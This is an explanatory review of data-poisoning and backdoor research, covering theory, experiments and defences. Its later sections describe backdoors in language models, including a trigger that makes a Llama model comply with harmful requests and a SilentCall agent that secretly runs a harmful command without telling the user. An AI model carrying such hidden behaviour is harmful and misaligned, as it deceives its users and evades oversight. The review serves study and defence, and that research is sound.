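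To predict the difficulty without running an attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and scored each test image by how often the networks classified it correctly throughout training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 planes with the highest scores and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. Some low-scoring images may have been easy targets because the clean network already got them wrong, but the gap remained in a smaller test where the final network was at least 98% confident of the right answer for the lower-scoring images. Attacks meant to make the network classify planes as birds succeeded on 91% of these, compared with 47% of the high-scoring images.

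The score is less useful for a typical image than the contrast between extremes suggests. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for the main attack and −0.51 for another. The score also failed on TinyImageNet, where one attack succeeded on 66% of the steadily learned images and 25% of the least steady ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class were too few to show a clear pattern.

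The amount of poison also matters. With 1% poison, nearly all photographs of dogs were easy targets, but with 0.1%, attacks succeeded on 26% of the steadily learned ones and 66% of the others. These results fit the idea that inputs needing fewer examples tolerate more poison, but steadiness during training does not directly measure n.

The difficulty of poisoning also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues measured the smallest single gradient step on a clean network's weights that produces that label. For eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the average step was shorter for the easiest wrong label than for the hardest.

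### Giving each example one vote

A learner can reduce the damage from a poisoned example by limiting how much of the model that example can affect. Wang and colleagues analyse Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and predicts by majority vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's contents, so adding or removing one example affects only one model.

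Suppose 250 models each train on a separate set of 200 CIFAR-10 images, and 140 of them classify a photograph as a cat while 60 choose "dog", the next most common answer. Each vote that switches from cat to dog reduces the 80-vote lead by two. An attacker who adds or removes up to 39 training images therefore can't change the answer, however extreme the poisoned examples are.

Splitting the training data into more parts reduces each poisoned example's influence on the vote but leaves each model with less data. If each model needs n examples for the vote to produce a clear majority, N examples can be split into N/n parts, and the vote can withstand on the order of N/n poisoned examples. If the conjecture is right, no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

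Kearns and Li linked the share of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate to the number of examples it needs. They showed how to make an algorithm that needs s clean examples tolerate a poisoned share of roughly log(s)/s, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* recounts. At that share, about one in every s random batches of s examples contains no poison, so training a separate model on each of enough batches should produce a good one.

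Wang and colleagues tested the idea in practice by improving data augmentation, which supplements the training images with altered copies. The models then matched their earlier accuracy with half as many CIFAR-10 images, and with a quarter to a third as many images of traffic signs. With the data divided into more parts, the vote provably withstood roughly twice as much poison on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as much on traffic signs, at similar accuracy. These results support using data-efficient learners in a vote, but the experiments did not test whether some other defence could exceed N/n.

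### What researchers can prove about a trained model

Decision trees limit the influence of extreme values because they choose their tests by counting the examples on each side of a threshold. A poisoned example far from the threshold counts no more than one close to it. But a few examples can change which of two almost equally good tests the algorithm picks, which alters the rest of the tree.

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents Antidote, a tool that can prove that poisoning would not change a decision tree's answer. Antidote assumes that an attacker contributed up to a given number of the training examples, and checks whether the tree would give the same answer without them. Training a tree on every possible remaining dataset would take far too long, so the tool works with ranges of counts instead. For example, if seven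 of the nine examples in a branch are white and up to two may be poison, the share of white among the legitimate examples is between 5/7 and 1, so white is the majority whichever examples the attacker added.

Drews and colleagues applied this to decision trees that use two tests to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. For 38 of 100 test digits, they proved that 64 poisoned examples among the 13,007 in the training set (about 0.5%) could not have changed the answer. For one digit, they proved this for 192 poisoned examples. The other digits may also be robust, because the ranges include combinations that no real dataset could produce. Deeper trees take much longer to check. On a black-and-white version of the digits, the average time rose from 0.3 seconds for trees with one test to 933 seconds for trees with four.

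Measuring how robust a dataset is to poisoning can be computationally hard, even for linear classifiers and an attacker who can only change labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as the smallest number of training labels that must change before some linear classifier fits the whole relabeled dataset and gives the attacker's answer on a chosen input. The paper proves that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP.

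The proof turns a known hard problem into a poisoning problem. The known problem is to find the fewest points that touch every line in a network of points joined by lines. Gupta and colleagues represent each point by a negative training example and each line by a positive one. They then choose a test input that can become negative only if, for every line, the attacker changes the label of the line or of a point at one of its ends. Changing a point's label is always at least as useful as changing a line's, so the smallest attack changes as many labels as there are points in the smallest set that touches every line, which is two for a triangle.

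The minimum number of training labels an attacker must change to alter a prediction is hard to compute in the worst case, but it can still be usefully bounded. Gupta and colleagues get a lower bound by splitting the training set, solving each part exactly and adding up the results. For an upper bound, they train a classifier on the data plus many copies of the test input with the attacker's label, then count its mistakes on the original training set. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% to about 32% of the training labels, and the lower bounds were often close to zero. On census data with 80,136 training examples, the average lower bound was 87 labels and the average upper bound was 2,542, which leaves the true minimum very uncertain.

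In one case, changing two labels among 1,404 handwritten digits was enough for a linear classifier to misclassify a 0 as a 4. But the definition requires only that such a classifier exists, and ordinary training may produce a different one. When the researchers changed the labels their method had selected in the same dataset and retrained, the classifier gave the answer the attacker wanted only 17% of the time on average.

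## What decides how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs?

Poison aimed at ordinary inputs has to overcome clean examples that train the model to answer correctly. A backdoor largely avoids this obstacle because clean training data rarely contain the trigger, so they have little effect on how the model responds to it. Manoj and Blum (2021) used this idea in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* to work out when a backdoor is possible.

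The setup has two labels and a set of candidate models that includes the correct rule. The attacker takes examples with one label, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true label, gives them the other label and puts them in the training set. The learner then picks any model with the fewest training errors.

### Room for extra behaviour

The memorisation capacity of a model class is the largest number of non-overlapping sets of inputs that the class can memorise. A class can memorise a group of sets if, for every way of giving each set a label, it contains a model that assigns those labels and still agrees with the correct rule on real inputs with probability 1. The sets must therefore have probability zero under the real data. If even 0.1% of real inputs fell into one of them, at least one choice of label for that set would be wrong on some real inputs.

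For a backdoor, the sets that matter are those the attacker can produce by adding a permitted trigger to the inputs of one class. Manoj and Blum proved two theorems about them:

- If the memorisation capacity for these sets is at least 1, a backdoor attack can succeed, however many clean examples the learner has.
- If it is 0, no backdoor attack can succeed under their definition.

The number of poisoned examples that suffices is a constant times

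(V + ln(1/δ)) / η,

where η is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the model class can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula, so the poison share can be as small as one likes if the clean dataset is large enough.

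The spam filter with an odd phrase as its trigger shows how this works. Suppose a linear filter flags a message when

a + b − w × c > 8,

where a and b are the message's two scores and c is 10 if it contains the phrase and 0 if not. No clean message contains the phrase, so the weight w can take any value without affecting clean messages. The scores of the four spam messages add up to 11 or 13. With w = 0, the filter flags all four even if they contain the phrase. With w = 0.6, the phrase lowers their totals to 5 or 7, and they all pass. The filter can therefore give either label to spam with the phrase, so its memorisation capacity is at least 1. More generally, Manoj and Blum show that linear classifiers in d dimensions have a capacity of at least d − s if the data occupy only s of them.

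If the training set also includes a copy of each spam message with the phrase, labelled "ordinary", any linear filter that fits all the training data must let these four messages through, however many clean messages there are. The original filter, which compares a message with the average of each group, can be backdoored only if poison makes up about 16% of the examples labelled "ordinary", whatever their number. One poisoned example was enough with four clean ordinary messages, but with 100 it would take 19. Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters therefore depends partly on the learner, and the theorem assumes one that fits its training data as closely as it can.

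The capacity can also be zero. Manoj and Blum prove this for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin when real inputs fill a solid convex region. In that case, any other boundary changes the label of some real inputs. But the theorem rules out only attacks that don't reduce accuracy on clean data, so an attack that causes one extra error in a million clean inputs might still succeed.

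Even a flexible learner can sometimes detect a backdoor. Manoj and Blum consider a learner that accepts only linear classifiers with as wide a margin as the clean data allow, and a trigger that changes inputs by no more than that margin. They show that with enough poisoned examples, no permitted classifier fits the whole training set, so the remaining training error is a sign of tampering.

### How quickly a classifier learns a backdoor

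Memorisation capacity shows whether a model class has room for a backdoor, but not how readily training will use it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured this by giving the poisoned examples gradually more weight. Their classifiers minimise

loss on clean data + β × loss on poisoned data + λ × penalty on large weights,

where β rises from 0 to 1. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on new inputs with the trigger, counting the attacker's label as correct, against β. If it drops steeply near β = 0, the classifier learns the backdoor even when the poison has little weight. Cinà and colleagues rescale the slope at that point so that 0 means no learning and values near 1 mean very fast learning.

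The experiments used linear classifiers and RBF SVMs, trained on pairs of classes from three image collections with 1,500 images per pair. Weaker regularisation, a larger poison share and a larger or more visible trigger each made the curve steeper. The loss on clean images hardly changed, so a system's owner would see little sign of the attack.

The linear spam filter suggests why regularisation and trigger size both matter. When the phrase counts as 10, a weight just above 0.5 lets all the spam through and adds about 0.25 to the sum of squared weights. If the phrase counted as only 1, the weight would have to exceed 5, adding more than 25. A strong penalty on large weights could prevent the filter from learning the second backdoor while barely affecting the first. Cinà and colleagues found that the weights of linear classifiers grew as the classifiers learned a backdoor.

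They also found settings at which a classifier was accurate on clean images but did not learn the backdoor. There were fewer such settings for stronger triggers, and the most robust settings lowered accuracy on clean images somewhat. For simple classifiers, designers can use the slope to look for these settings without retraining on poisoned data each time.

The slope was less useful for neural networks because it was above 0.99 for every network tested when the poison had a weight of 0.01, even though the backdoor's success varied widely. The networks were pretrained, then trained further on ten classes of photographs. The table shows the percentage of triggered test images that received the attacker's label.

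| Poison share (Cinà and colleagues) | Passes through the data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 42 | 72 |
| 5% | 50 | 53 | 81 |
| 15% | 10 | 88 | 94 |
| 15% | 50 | 89 | 95 |

The larger network, ResNet-50, learned the backdoor more fully in every case, and longer training also helped the attacker. All eight networks classified at least 95% of clean images correctly. Because the size of the training set was fixed, a larger poison share also meant more poisoned examples, so these results cannot show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples mattered.

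### Count or share?

To tell whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data, researchers have to hold the number fixed while changing the amount of clean data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

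The planted behaviour was very simple, with the model meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as a success if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. This more than twentyfold drop in share had little effect on the attack.

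Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after training on about the same number of poisoned documents, even though the larger models had by then trained on far more clean text. This is further evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

Souly and colleagues found a similar result for a slightly more complex behaviour. They resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

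Count also dominated in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a pretrained model to a task. Here the backdoor made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. For n training examples, m of them poisoned, Souly and colleagues fitted

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^m).

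By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the results about as well, so this one is not a reliable guide to much larger datasets.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on training settings, even for the same model and behaviour. In a separate experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing the size of the training steps by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for a success rate above 80% from 20 to 90.

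### A higher threshold for an agent

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that acts as an agent by sending commands to other software. The backdoor made the model carry out a harmful command alongside the requested one without telling the user. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

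Pallakonda and colleagues found that no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and that success became common only at about 1,000 or more. 750 examples were not enough even when they made up 49% of the training set. Success showed no steady trend as the poisoned share of the training set increased.

This supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but over a narrower range. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues. The threshold was also not a sharp cutoff, since four runs with the same data and almost the same final training loss had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, depending on the random seed.

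The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 did. Clean examples apparently teach the model not to misbehave when the trigger is absent, so an attacker who uses too much poison is easier to detect.

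The more complex behaviour may explain the higher threshold, but the studies also used different models, training methods and definitions of success. To isolate the effect of complexity, researchers would have to plant simple and complex behaviours in the same model with the same settings.

### When clean data teach the opposite

Clean data matter much more when they already cover what the poison targets. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tried to make text-to-image models draw the wrong thing for an ordinary word, such as a cat for "dog". Anyone who uses the word gets the wrong picture, so this is not strictly a backdoor.

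These models train on hundreds of millions of images, but only a small fraction show any one concept. Shan and colleagues call this concept sparsity. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the concepts they examined each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000. Even when they counted related words, such as "puppy" for "dog", more than 92% of concepts were each linked to less than 0.2% of the images. An attacker who targets one concept therefore has to outweigh only the small part of the dataset linked to it.

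In one experiment, an image generator was trained from scratch on a million images, with an average of 2,260 clean images related to each targeted concept. Adding 500 mislabelled images made the model draw the wrong thing 77% of the time, according to an automatic classifier, and adding 1,000 raised this to 92%. In a comparison of 15 concepts, those that appeared less often in the training data were easier to poison. The number of images of a concept and related concepts was a better predictor of how easily it could be poisoned than the number of captions containing the word for it.

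Shan and colleagues then tested competition by adding clean images related to the target. The number of poisoned images needed for a 90% success rate rose in proportion to the number of related clean ones. With poison designed to have the greatest effect, the number needed averaged about 2% of the related clean images. At that rate, a concept with 2,260 related images would need about 45 poisoned ones, and a concept with ten times as many would need about 450. In this test, success depended on the share of poison among related data, not in the whole dataset.

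The 2% rule does not seem to extend to clean data from earlier training. Image generators had already been trained on an average of 986,000 clean images per concept, so the rule would require almost 20,000 poisoned ones. Yet when Shan and colleagues updated these models with 100,000 new images, adding 1,000 that were simply mislabelled was enough for a success rate above 90%. Clean images probably protect a model more when it trains on them alongside the poisoned ones.

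### Poison share and general quality

Poison can also make a model worse at ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this effect instead of the success of a backdoor. They trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing different shares of poison, and compared each with a clean model trained on the same number of tokens. On clean text, the relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law,

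increase ≈ C × p^a,

where p is the poison share. The values of C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training, and a was generally not a whole number.

This is surprising because a smooth loss would normally give a = 2. A fully trained clean model is at the minimum of its loss. A small share of poison moves it by a distance proportional to p, and near the minimum, the loss rises with the square of that distance, so doubling the poison would quadruple the damage.

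Halder and colleagues explain other exponents with a simplified model in which each training example carries information about only one of many coordinates, and rare examples can be very large. The probability that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q). The learner limits the influence of extreme values, using the cutoff that does least damage at each poison share. The exponent then depends on how much clean data there is per coordinate:

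- With few clean examples per coordinate, a single poisoned example can dominate the coordinate it hits, and the damage grows as p^(q/(q+2)).
- With many, clean examples dilute the poison, and the damage grows as p^(2−2/q).

For q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 when clean data are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful, so reducing the poison share from 1% to 0.01% would cut the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. Simulations of the simplified model matched these exponents. Applying the theory to language models requires further assumptions, including that training length acts as the cutoff on extreme values.

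### Does competition explain the difference?

The results on count and share may be compatible if clean examples counteract poisoned ones mainly when they teach a different response to similar inputs. Clean text contains no such examples for a trigger that never occurs in it, so adding more would barely change the number of poisoned documents needed. When the trigger is an ordinary word, there are many such examples, and the attacker needs more poisoned documents as related clean data accumulate. The theorems by Manoj and Blum and the simplified model by Halder and colleagues both fit this explanation.

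In the Llama fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues always included as many examples of refused harmful requests as poisoned examples, and increased only the number of harmless requests. The clean data most closely related to the backdoor therefore never grew relative to the poison. The experiments show that adding unrelated clean data offers little protection, but they don't show whether adding more refusals would.

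This explanation remains an interpretation. Shan and colleagues tested competition using ordinary words, but none of these studies varied how often a backdoor's trigger appeared in clean data. A direct test would keep the poisoned documents fixed and add the trigger to more and more clean documents, with normal text following it. If competition is the reason, the number of poisoned documents needed should rise with the number of clean documents containing the trigger.

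Clean data can weaken a backdoor without contradicting it, which suggests that competition is not the whole explanation. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data without the trigger gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. In fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples after the poison almost eliminated it. New updates may weaken the backdoor by overwriting the same weights. Under the lethal dose conjecture, tolerance to poison grows with the size of the training set, but the conjecture concerns the best possible defence, so it does not settle what happens in ordinary training.

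Competition also does not directly account for the power law. The poisoned texts that Halder and colleagues used also contained a trigger, so a model could in principle learn them without getting worse at ordinary text. Quality may instead fall because poisoned examples take up capacity and training time that clean text would otherwise use. Loss of quality is also a different outcome from backdoor success, so it can depend on the poisoned share of the training data even if backdoor success depends on the number of poisoned examples.

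### Do larger models learn poison faster?

Larger language models generally learn more from each example, which could make them easier to poison. In 2024 Dillon Bowen and colleagues concluded that larger models are more susceptible, although the Gemma-2 family did not follow this trend. Model size had no consistent effect on evasion.

In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, similar numbers of poisoned documents worked at every model size, so larger models were not clearly more or less vulnerable. Larger models also trained on more clean text, which may have diluted the poison and masked a greater ability to learn from each poisoned document. But any dilution was probably small, because changing the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size made little difference. The experiments also tested only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so they could have missed moderate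 differences between sizes. For example, the results would have looked much the same if the largest model had needed 110 documents and the smallest 240.

Pallakonda and colleagues also planted their backdoor in a model with 8 billion parameters, using their full set of poisoned data. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests in both this model and the smaller one. These rates are too close to 100% to show whether model size has an effect. Comparing the two models near the threshold of 750 to 1,000 examples would be more informative.

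The effect of model size on damage to general quality may depend on the amount of poison. Halder and colleagues found that both C and a increased with model size in their experiments with random text. A larger C means more damage, but a larger a means the damage shrinks faster as the poison share falls. For example, if C doubled and a rose from 1 to 1.2, damage to the larger model would be about 26% greater at a poison share of 10%, but about 20% smaller at 1%.

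## Does protection against one attack weaken a model against another?

A model with spare capacity has room to learn a backdoor, but one with too little capacity cannot follow the correct boundary everywhere, and an attacker can exploit its errors. Papernot and colleagues base a "no free lunch" argument on the second problem. They argue that accuracy and robustness are in tension because a learner has to choose from a limited class of models using limited data. They see no conflict in principle, since nobody can fool a classifier that is right on every possible input.

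Evasion can be described as replacing the ordinary distribution of inputs with another one. An attack is α-effective if even the best model in the class for the new distribution has a loss α higher than the best model for the ordinary one. This definition excludes attacks that the learner could defeat by retraining the same kind of model on attacked inputs.

For example, suppose a filter gives each message a score and labels it spam if the score is above a threshold. The scores of 99% of messages are spread evenly between 0 and 7, and only those above 5 are spam. The scores of the other 1% are spread evenly between 7 and 10, and only those between 8 and 9 are spam. The best threshold is 5, with an error of 0.67%. If an attacker sends only messages that score above 7, even the best threshold for those messages has an error of 33%, so α is about 33 percentage points.

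Now let L be the lowest loss on ordinary inputs, and suppose an attacker is present with probability q. Any model in the class then has an expected loss of at least

(1 − q) × L + q × (L + α) = L + qα.

Choosing at random among several models does not help, because the average of their losses cannot be lower than the lowest of them. With q = 10%, the filter's error is at least 3.9%, but the best threshold gives 7.3% because no single threshold suits both kinds of message.

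A filter with four thresholds could classify every message correctly. Papernot and colleagues' other theorem generalises this: if a richer class of models lowers the smallest achievable loss by β on any distribution, some model in that class has a loss below L + qα − β. But they acknowledge that the attacker may also find an attack that is effective against the richer class.

The theorem also seems to require that a single model can do well on both ordinary and attacked inputs. In the task by Tsipras and colleagues, one classifier can be almost perfect on ordinary inputs and another can be almost perfect on attacked ones, but if half the inputs are attacked, no classifier, however complex, gets more than 95% of the inputs right.

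Both theorems assume that there is enough data to find the best model in the class and that an effective attack exists. Papernot and colleagues leave open when such an attack exists. The claim that a fixed dataset creates a tension rests on an informal argument about overfitting. In the example, only about ten of 1,000 training messages would score above 7, and the richer filter would have to set three of its four thresholds using those ten.

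A higher-capacity model can be less safe than a simpler one, even with unlimited data. In *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) studied classifiers whose inputs are single numbers and attackers who shift the data's averages or spread. They proved that, under mild conditions, moving the decision boundaries away from their most accurate positions makes accuracy less sensitive to such shifts. In their numerical examples, simpler classifiers sometimes did better under attack than more complex ones.

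### Factors that defences and attacks share

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, conjecture that a defence against one risk affects others by changing how much the model overfits or memorises. They measure overfitting as the gap between accuracy on training and test data, and memorisation of an example as how much more likely the model is to output that example's label when trained with the example than without it.

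The table shows how four of their factors relate to defences and risks. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. A long tail means many classes have few examples.

| Factor, as it grows (Duddu and colleagues) | Effect on defences | Effect on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Helps adversarial training | Raises poisoning and membership inference, lowers theft of the model through its answers |
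| Dataset size | Helps adversarial training | Lowers membership inference |
| Number of attributes | Lowers the quality of explanations | Lowers reconstruction of training records |
| Length of the tail | Hinders adversarial training, helps outlier removal | Raises evasion, poisoning and membership inference |

To predict how a defence will affect another risk, a researcher looks for factors that the defence and the risk share. If both rise or both fall with a factor, the defence should increase the risk. Otherwise, the defence should reduce it.

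When the factors point in different directions, experts judge which one dominates, which makes the framework hard to refute. For the effect of adversarial training on membership inference, four shared factors point to a lower risk and two to a higher one. Published experiments found a higher risk, which fits the framework only if the dominant factor is one of those two. The framework gives that role to the difference between the model's behaviour on training data and on other data.

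Duddu and colleagues tested two new predictions on census records. They expected that training a model to treat groups equally would make people's records harder to reconstruct from its outputs, but only if the records had few attributes. With 10 attributes, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95. With 20 or 30, it hardly changed.

They also expected explanations of a model's answers to reveal the make-up of its training data. Their attack used explanations to tell whether women made up half or a tenth of the training set. With one explanation method, the attack's accuracy fell from 81% to 50%, no better than guessing, as the number of attributes rose from 15 to 35. It rose from 48% to 70% as the network grew from 5,762 to 733,314 parameters. The 70% is hard to reconcile with the 50%, because it apparently comes from the same network, but with all 42 attributes.

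The predicted directions were right, but neither test involved evasion or poisoning. For adversarial training and poisoning, capacity predicts a higher risk and tail length a lower one, and Duddu and colleagues say that their guideline does not cover this pair. They also stress that the framework identifies correlations, not causes. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), who present *Amulet*, a software library for measuring such interactions, note that the factors have not yet been comprehensively evaluated. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) tested about 700 combinations of defences in *Landseer* and found that the results also depend on the order of the defences and the stage at which each one acts.

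### Adversarial training and backdoors

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, directly tested how adversarial training affects vulnerability to backdoors. They trained networks of the same design with and without adversarial training on the same kind of poisoned data. The trigger was a small sticker in the bottom-right corner, 3 pixels square on the digit images and CIFAR-10 and 21 pixels square on ImageNet. They added it only to images of the class the attacker wanted the trigger to produce, so every label stayed correct. They poisoned 5% of the images, apparently of that class rather than of the whole dataset, since one ImageNet class makes up only about 0.1% of the images.

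The table gives percentages for ordinary training, then for adversarial training.

| Dataset (Weng and colleagues) | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under evasion attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1 → 98.8 | 0 → 93.4 | 17.2 → 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 → 79.3 | 0 → 48.9 | 64.1 → 99.9 |
| ImageNet | 72.4 → 55.5 | 0.1 → 18.4 | 3.9 → 65.4 |

With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, backdoor success rose from 15% to 89%. A training method that provides proofs of robustness similarly raised it from 36% to 92% on the digits.

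Weng and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes a network rely on robust features, including the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack used in training had the standard budget of 8/255, which is too small to erase a sticker. Their evidence for this explanation was a visual comparison of which pixels influenced the networks. A NeurIPS reviewer called the analysis of causes too preliminary, and the conference's meta-review (2020) suggested the narrower claim that robust models tend to pick up triggers that agree with the label.

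Whether a poisoned image's label is correct may matter because examples that a network already classifies correctly by a wide margin have little further effect on its weights. An ordinary network can reach that margin on correctly labeled images using non-robust features, so it learns little from the trigger. Adversarial training makes those features unreliable, which makes the trigger more useful. When the labels are false, the trigger is useful from the start, and Weng and colleagues' ordinary networks learned such backdoors with success rates of 96% or more.

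This cannot be the whole explanation, because a network can become easier to backdoor without becoming harder to evade. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, adding layers that filter noise from the network's internal signals raised backdoor success from 64% to 99.6%, while accuracy under evasion attack stayed at zero.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the effect of adversarial training on backdoor attacks also depends on the perturbations used in training. When the poisoned CIFAR-10 images carried a sticker and kept their correct labels, larger ℓ∞ budgets at first increased the backdoor's success rate, which was 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 the success rate fell to nearly zero, but accuracy on clean images was only about 70%.

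Training on images whose pixels an attack had slightly shifted worked much better. It cut the sticker's success rate to 3% with 84% accuracy on clean images, perhaps because the shifts distort the sticker. Random shifts that reduced accuracy by about as much left the success rate at 45%. In contrast, training on shifted pixels did not work well against a backdoor that blends a faint picture into the whole image, while adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of only 4/255 cut that backdoor's success rate from 98% to 5%.

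### Resisting poison by fitting less

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analysed a conflict between resisting poison and learning well. The analysis uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similarities to the training examples and serves as a model of very wide networks. It assumes that the m poisoned examples are nearly identical to one another and that clean examples have a negligible effect on the response to the trigger. For a common kernel and an input very close to the poison, the poison moves the score towards the attacker's target by a fraction

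m / (nλ + m),

where n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the penalty on complexity. With n = 50,000 and λ = 0.001, 50 poisoned examples move the score halfway and 450 move it 90% of the way. If λ stays fixed as the dataset grows, the attacker needs a constant share of poison. If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a constant number is enough.

The proposed defence penalises the squared length of the input gradient, with strength κ. Granziol proved that this lowers the model's effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent patterns it can fit. In a simplified case, the model fits a share s/(s + λ + κg) of a pattern, where s is the pattern's strength and g measures how sharply it varies with the input. With s = 1 and λ = 0.1, the share falls from 91% without the penalty to 50% when κg = 0.9. The penalty also suppresses genuine patterns that vary as sharply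 as the poison.

The paper also states that the error on the training data must rise. The proof in its appendix covers a related change, making the kernel smoother, and assumes that the model then fits every pattern less closely. But the total strength of the patterns stays the same, so some grow stronger as others weaken, and the model fits the patterns that grew stronger more closely than before. If the correct labels follow smooth patterns, the error may rise only slightly.

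In experiments on CIFAR photographs with 2% poison, the trade-off was clear. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then backdoor success, in percent.

| Passes through the data (Granziol) | κ = 10,000 | κ = 30,000 | κ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80.9 / 82.1 | 79.2 / 72.0 | 75.2 / 6.6 |
| 450 | 84.2 / 88.2 | 82.3 / 82.0 | 79.1 / 70.7 |

Granziol concludes that longer training can make models both accurate and robust. The table only modestly supports this, because five times as much training under the strongest penalty gave almost the same result as 90 passes under the middle one. The paper also concludes that no defence can eliminate poisoning without sacrificing expressive power, but the proof covers only one defence.

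This analysis does not necessarily contradict Weng and colleagues, even though adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget also penalises the input gradient to first order. The poison here had false labels, and the assumption that clean examples hardly affect the response to the trigger leaves out any competition between the trigger and an image's own features. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the strength of adversarial training matters too, since a large enough ℓ∞ budget did suppress the sticker, though it greatly reduced accuracy.

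### When one defence helps against both

Demontis and colleagues found that smaller input gradients helped protect their models against evasion and, less reliably, against poisoning. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), adversarial training can also counter both evasion and poisoning that slightly alters training inputs.

The reason is simple if the labels are correct. Suppose a poisoner moves a training image x to x′, a distance of at most ε. The original image then lies within ε of x′, so

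largest loss within ε of x′ ≥ loss at x.

Adversarial training with budget ε minimises the left-hand side, so if it succeeds, the loss on the original image is also low. But it may not succeed. Duddu and colleagues describe a poison designed by Wen and colleagues that lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained models by altering the features those models rely on.

These cases differ from the sticker backdoor in whether the attack used during training can undo or disrupt the poisoner's change. If it can, the model learns not to depend on that change. Otherwise, the poisoned pattern may become more useful to the model as it loses other features.

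Conversely, a defence against poisoning can make evasion easier. Differentially private training clips each example's gradient and adds noise, which limits how much one example can affect the model. Duddu and colleagues cite evidence that this training also leaves training examples closer to the decision boundary, though another study found that it can produce robust models with suitable settings. Its protection against poisoning is uncertain too. In Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it lowered average backdoor success only from 97% to 76%, while accuracy fell from 94% to 71%.

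A defender rarely knows the trigger in advance, so Gao and colleagues trained models on images altered with both ℓ∞ changes and shifted pixels. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell to 2.4%, with 82% accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100, one blended trigger still succeeded 23% of the time. The ℓ∞ budget was only 2/255, a quarter of the standard one, so the low backdoor success rate does not imply strong protection against evasion.
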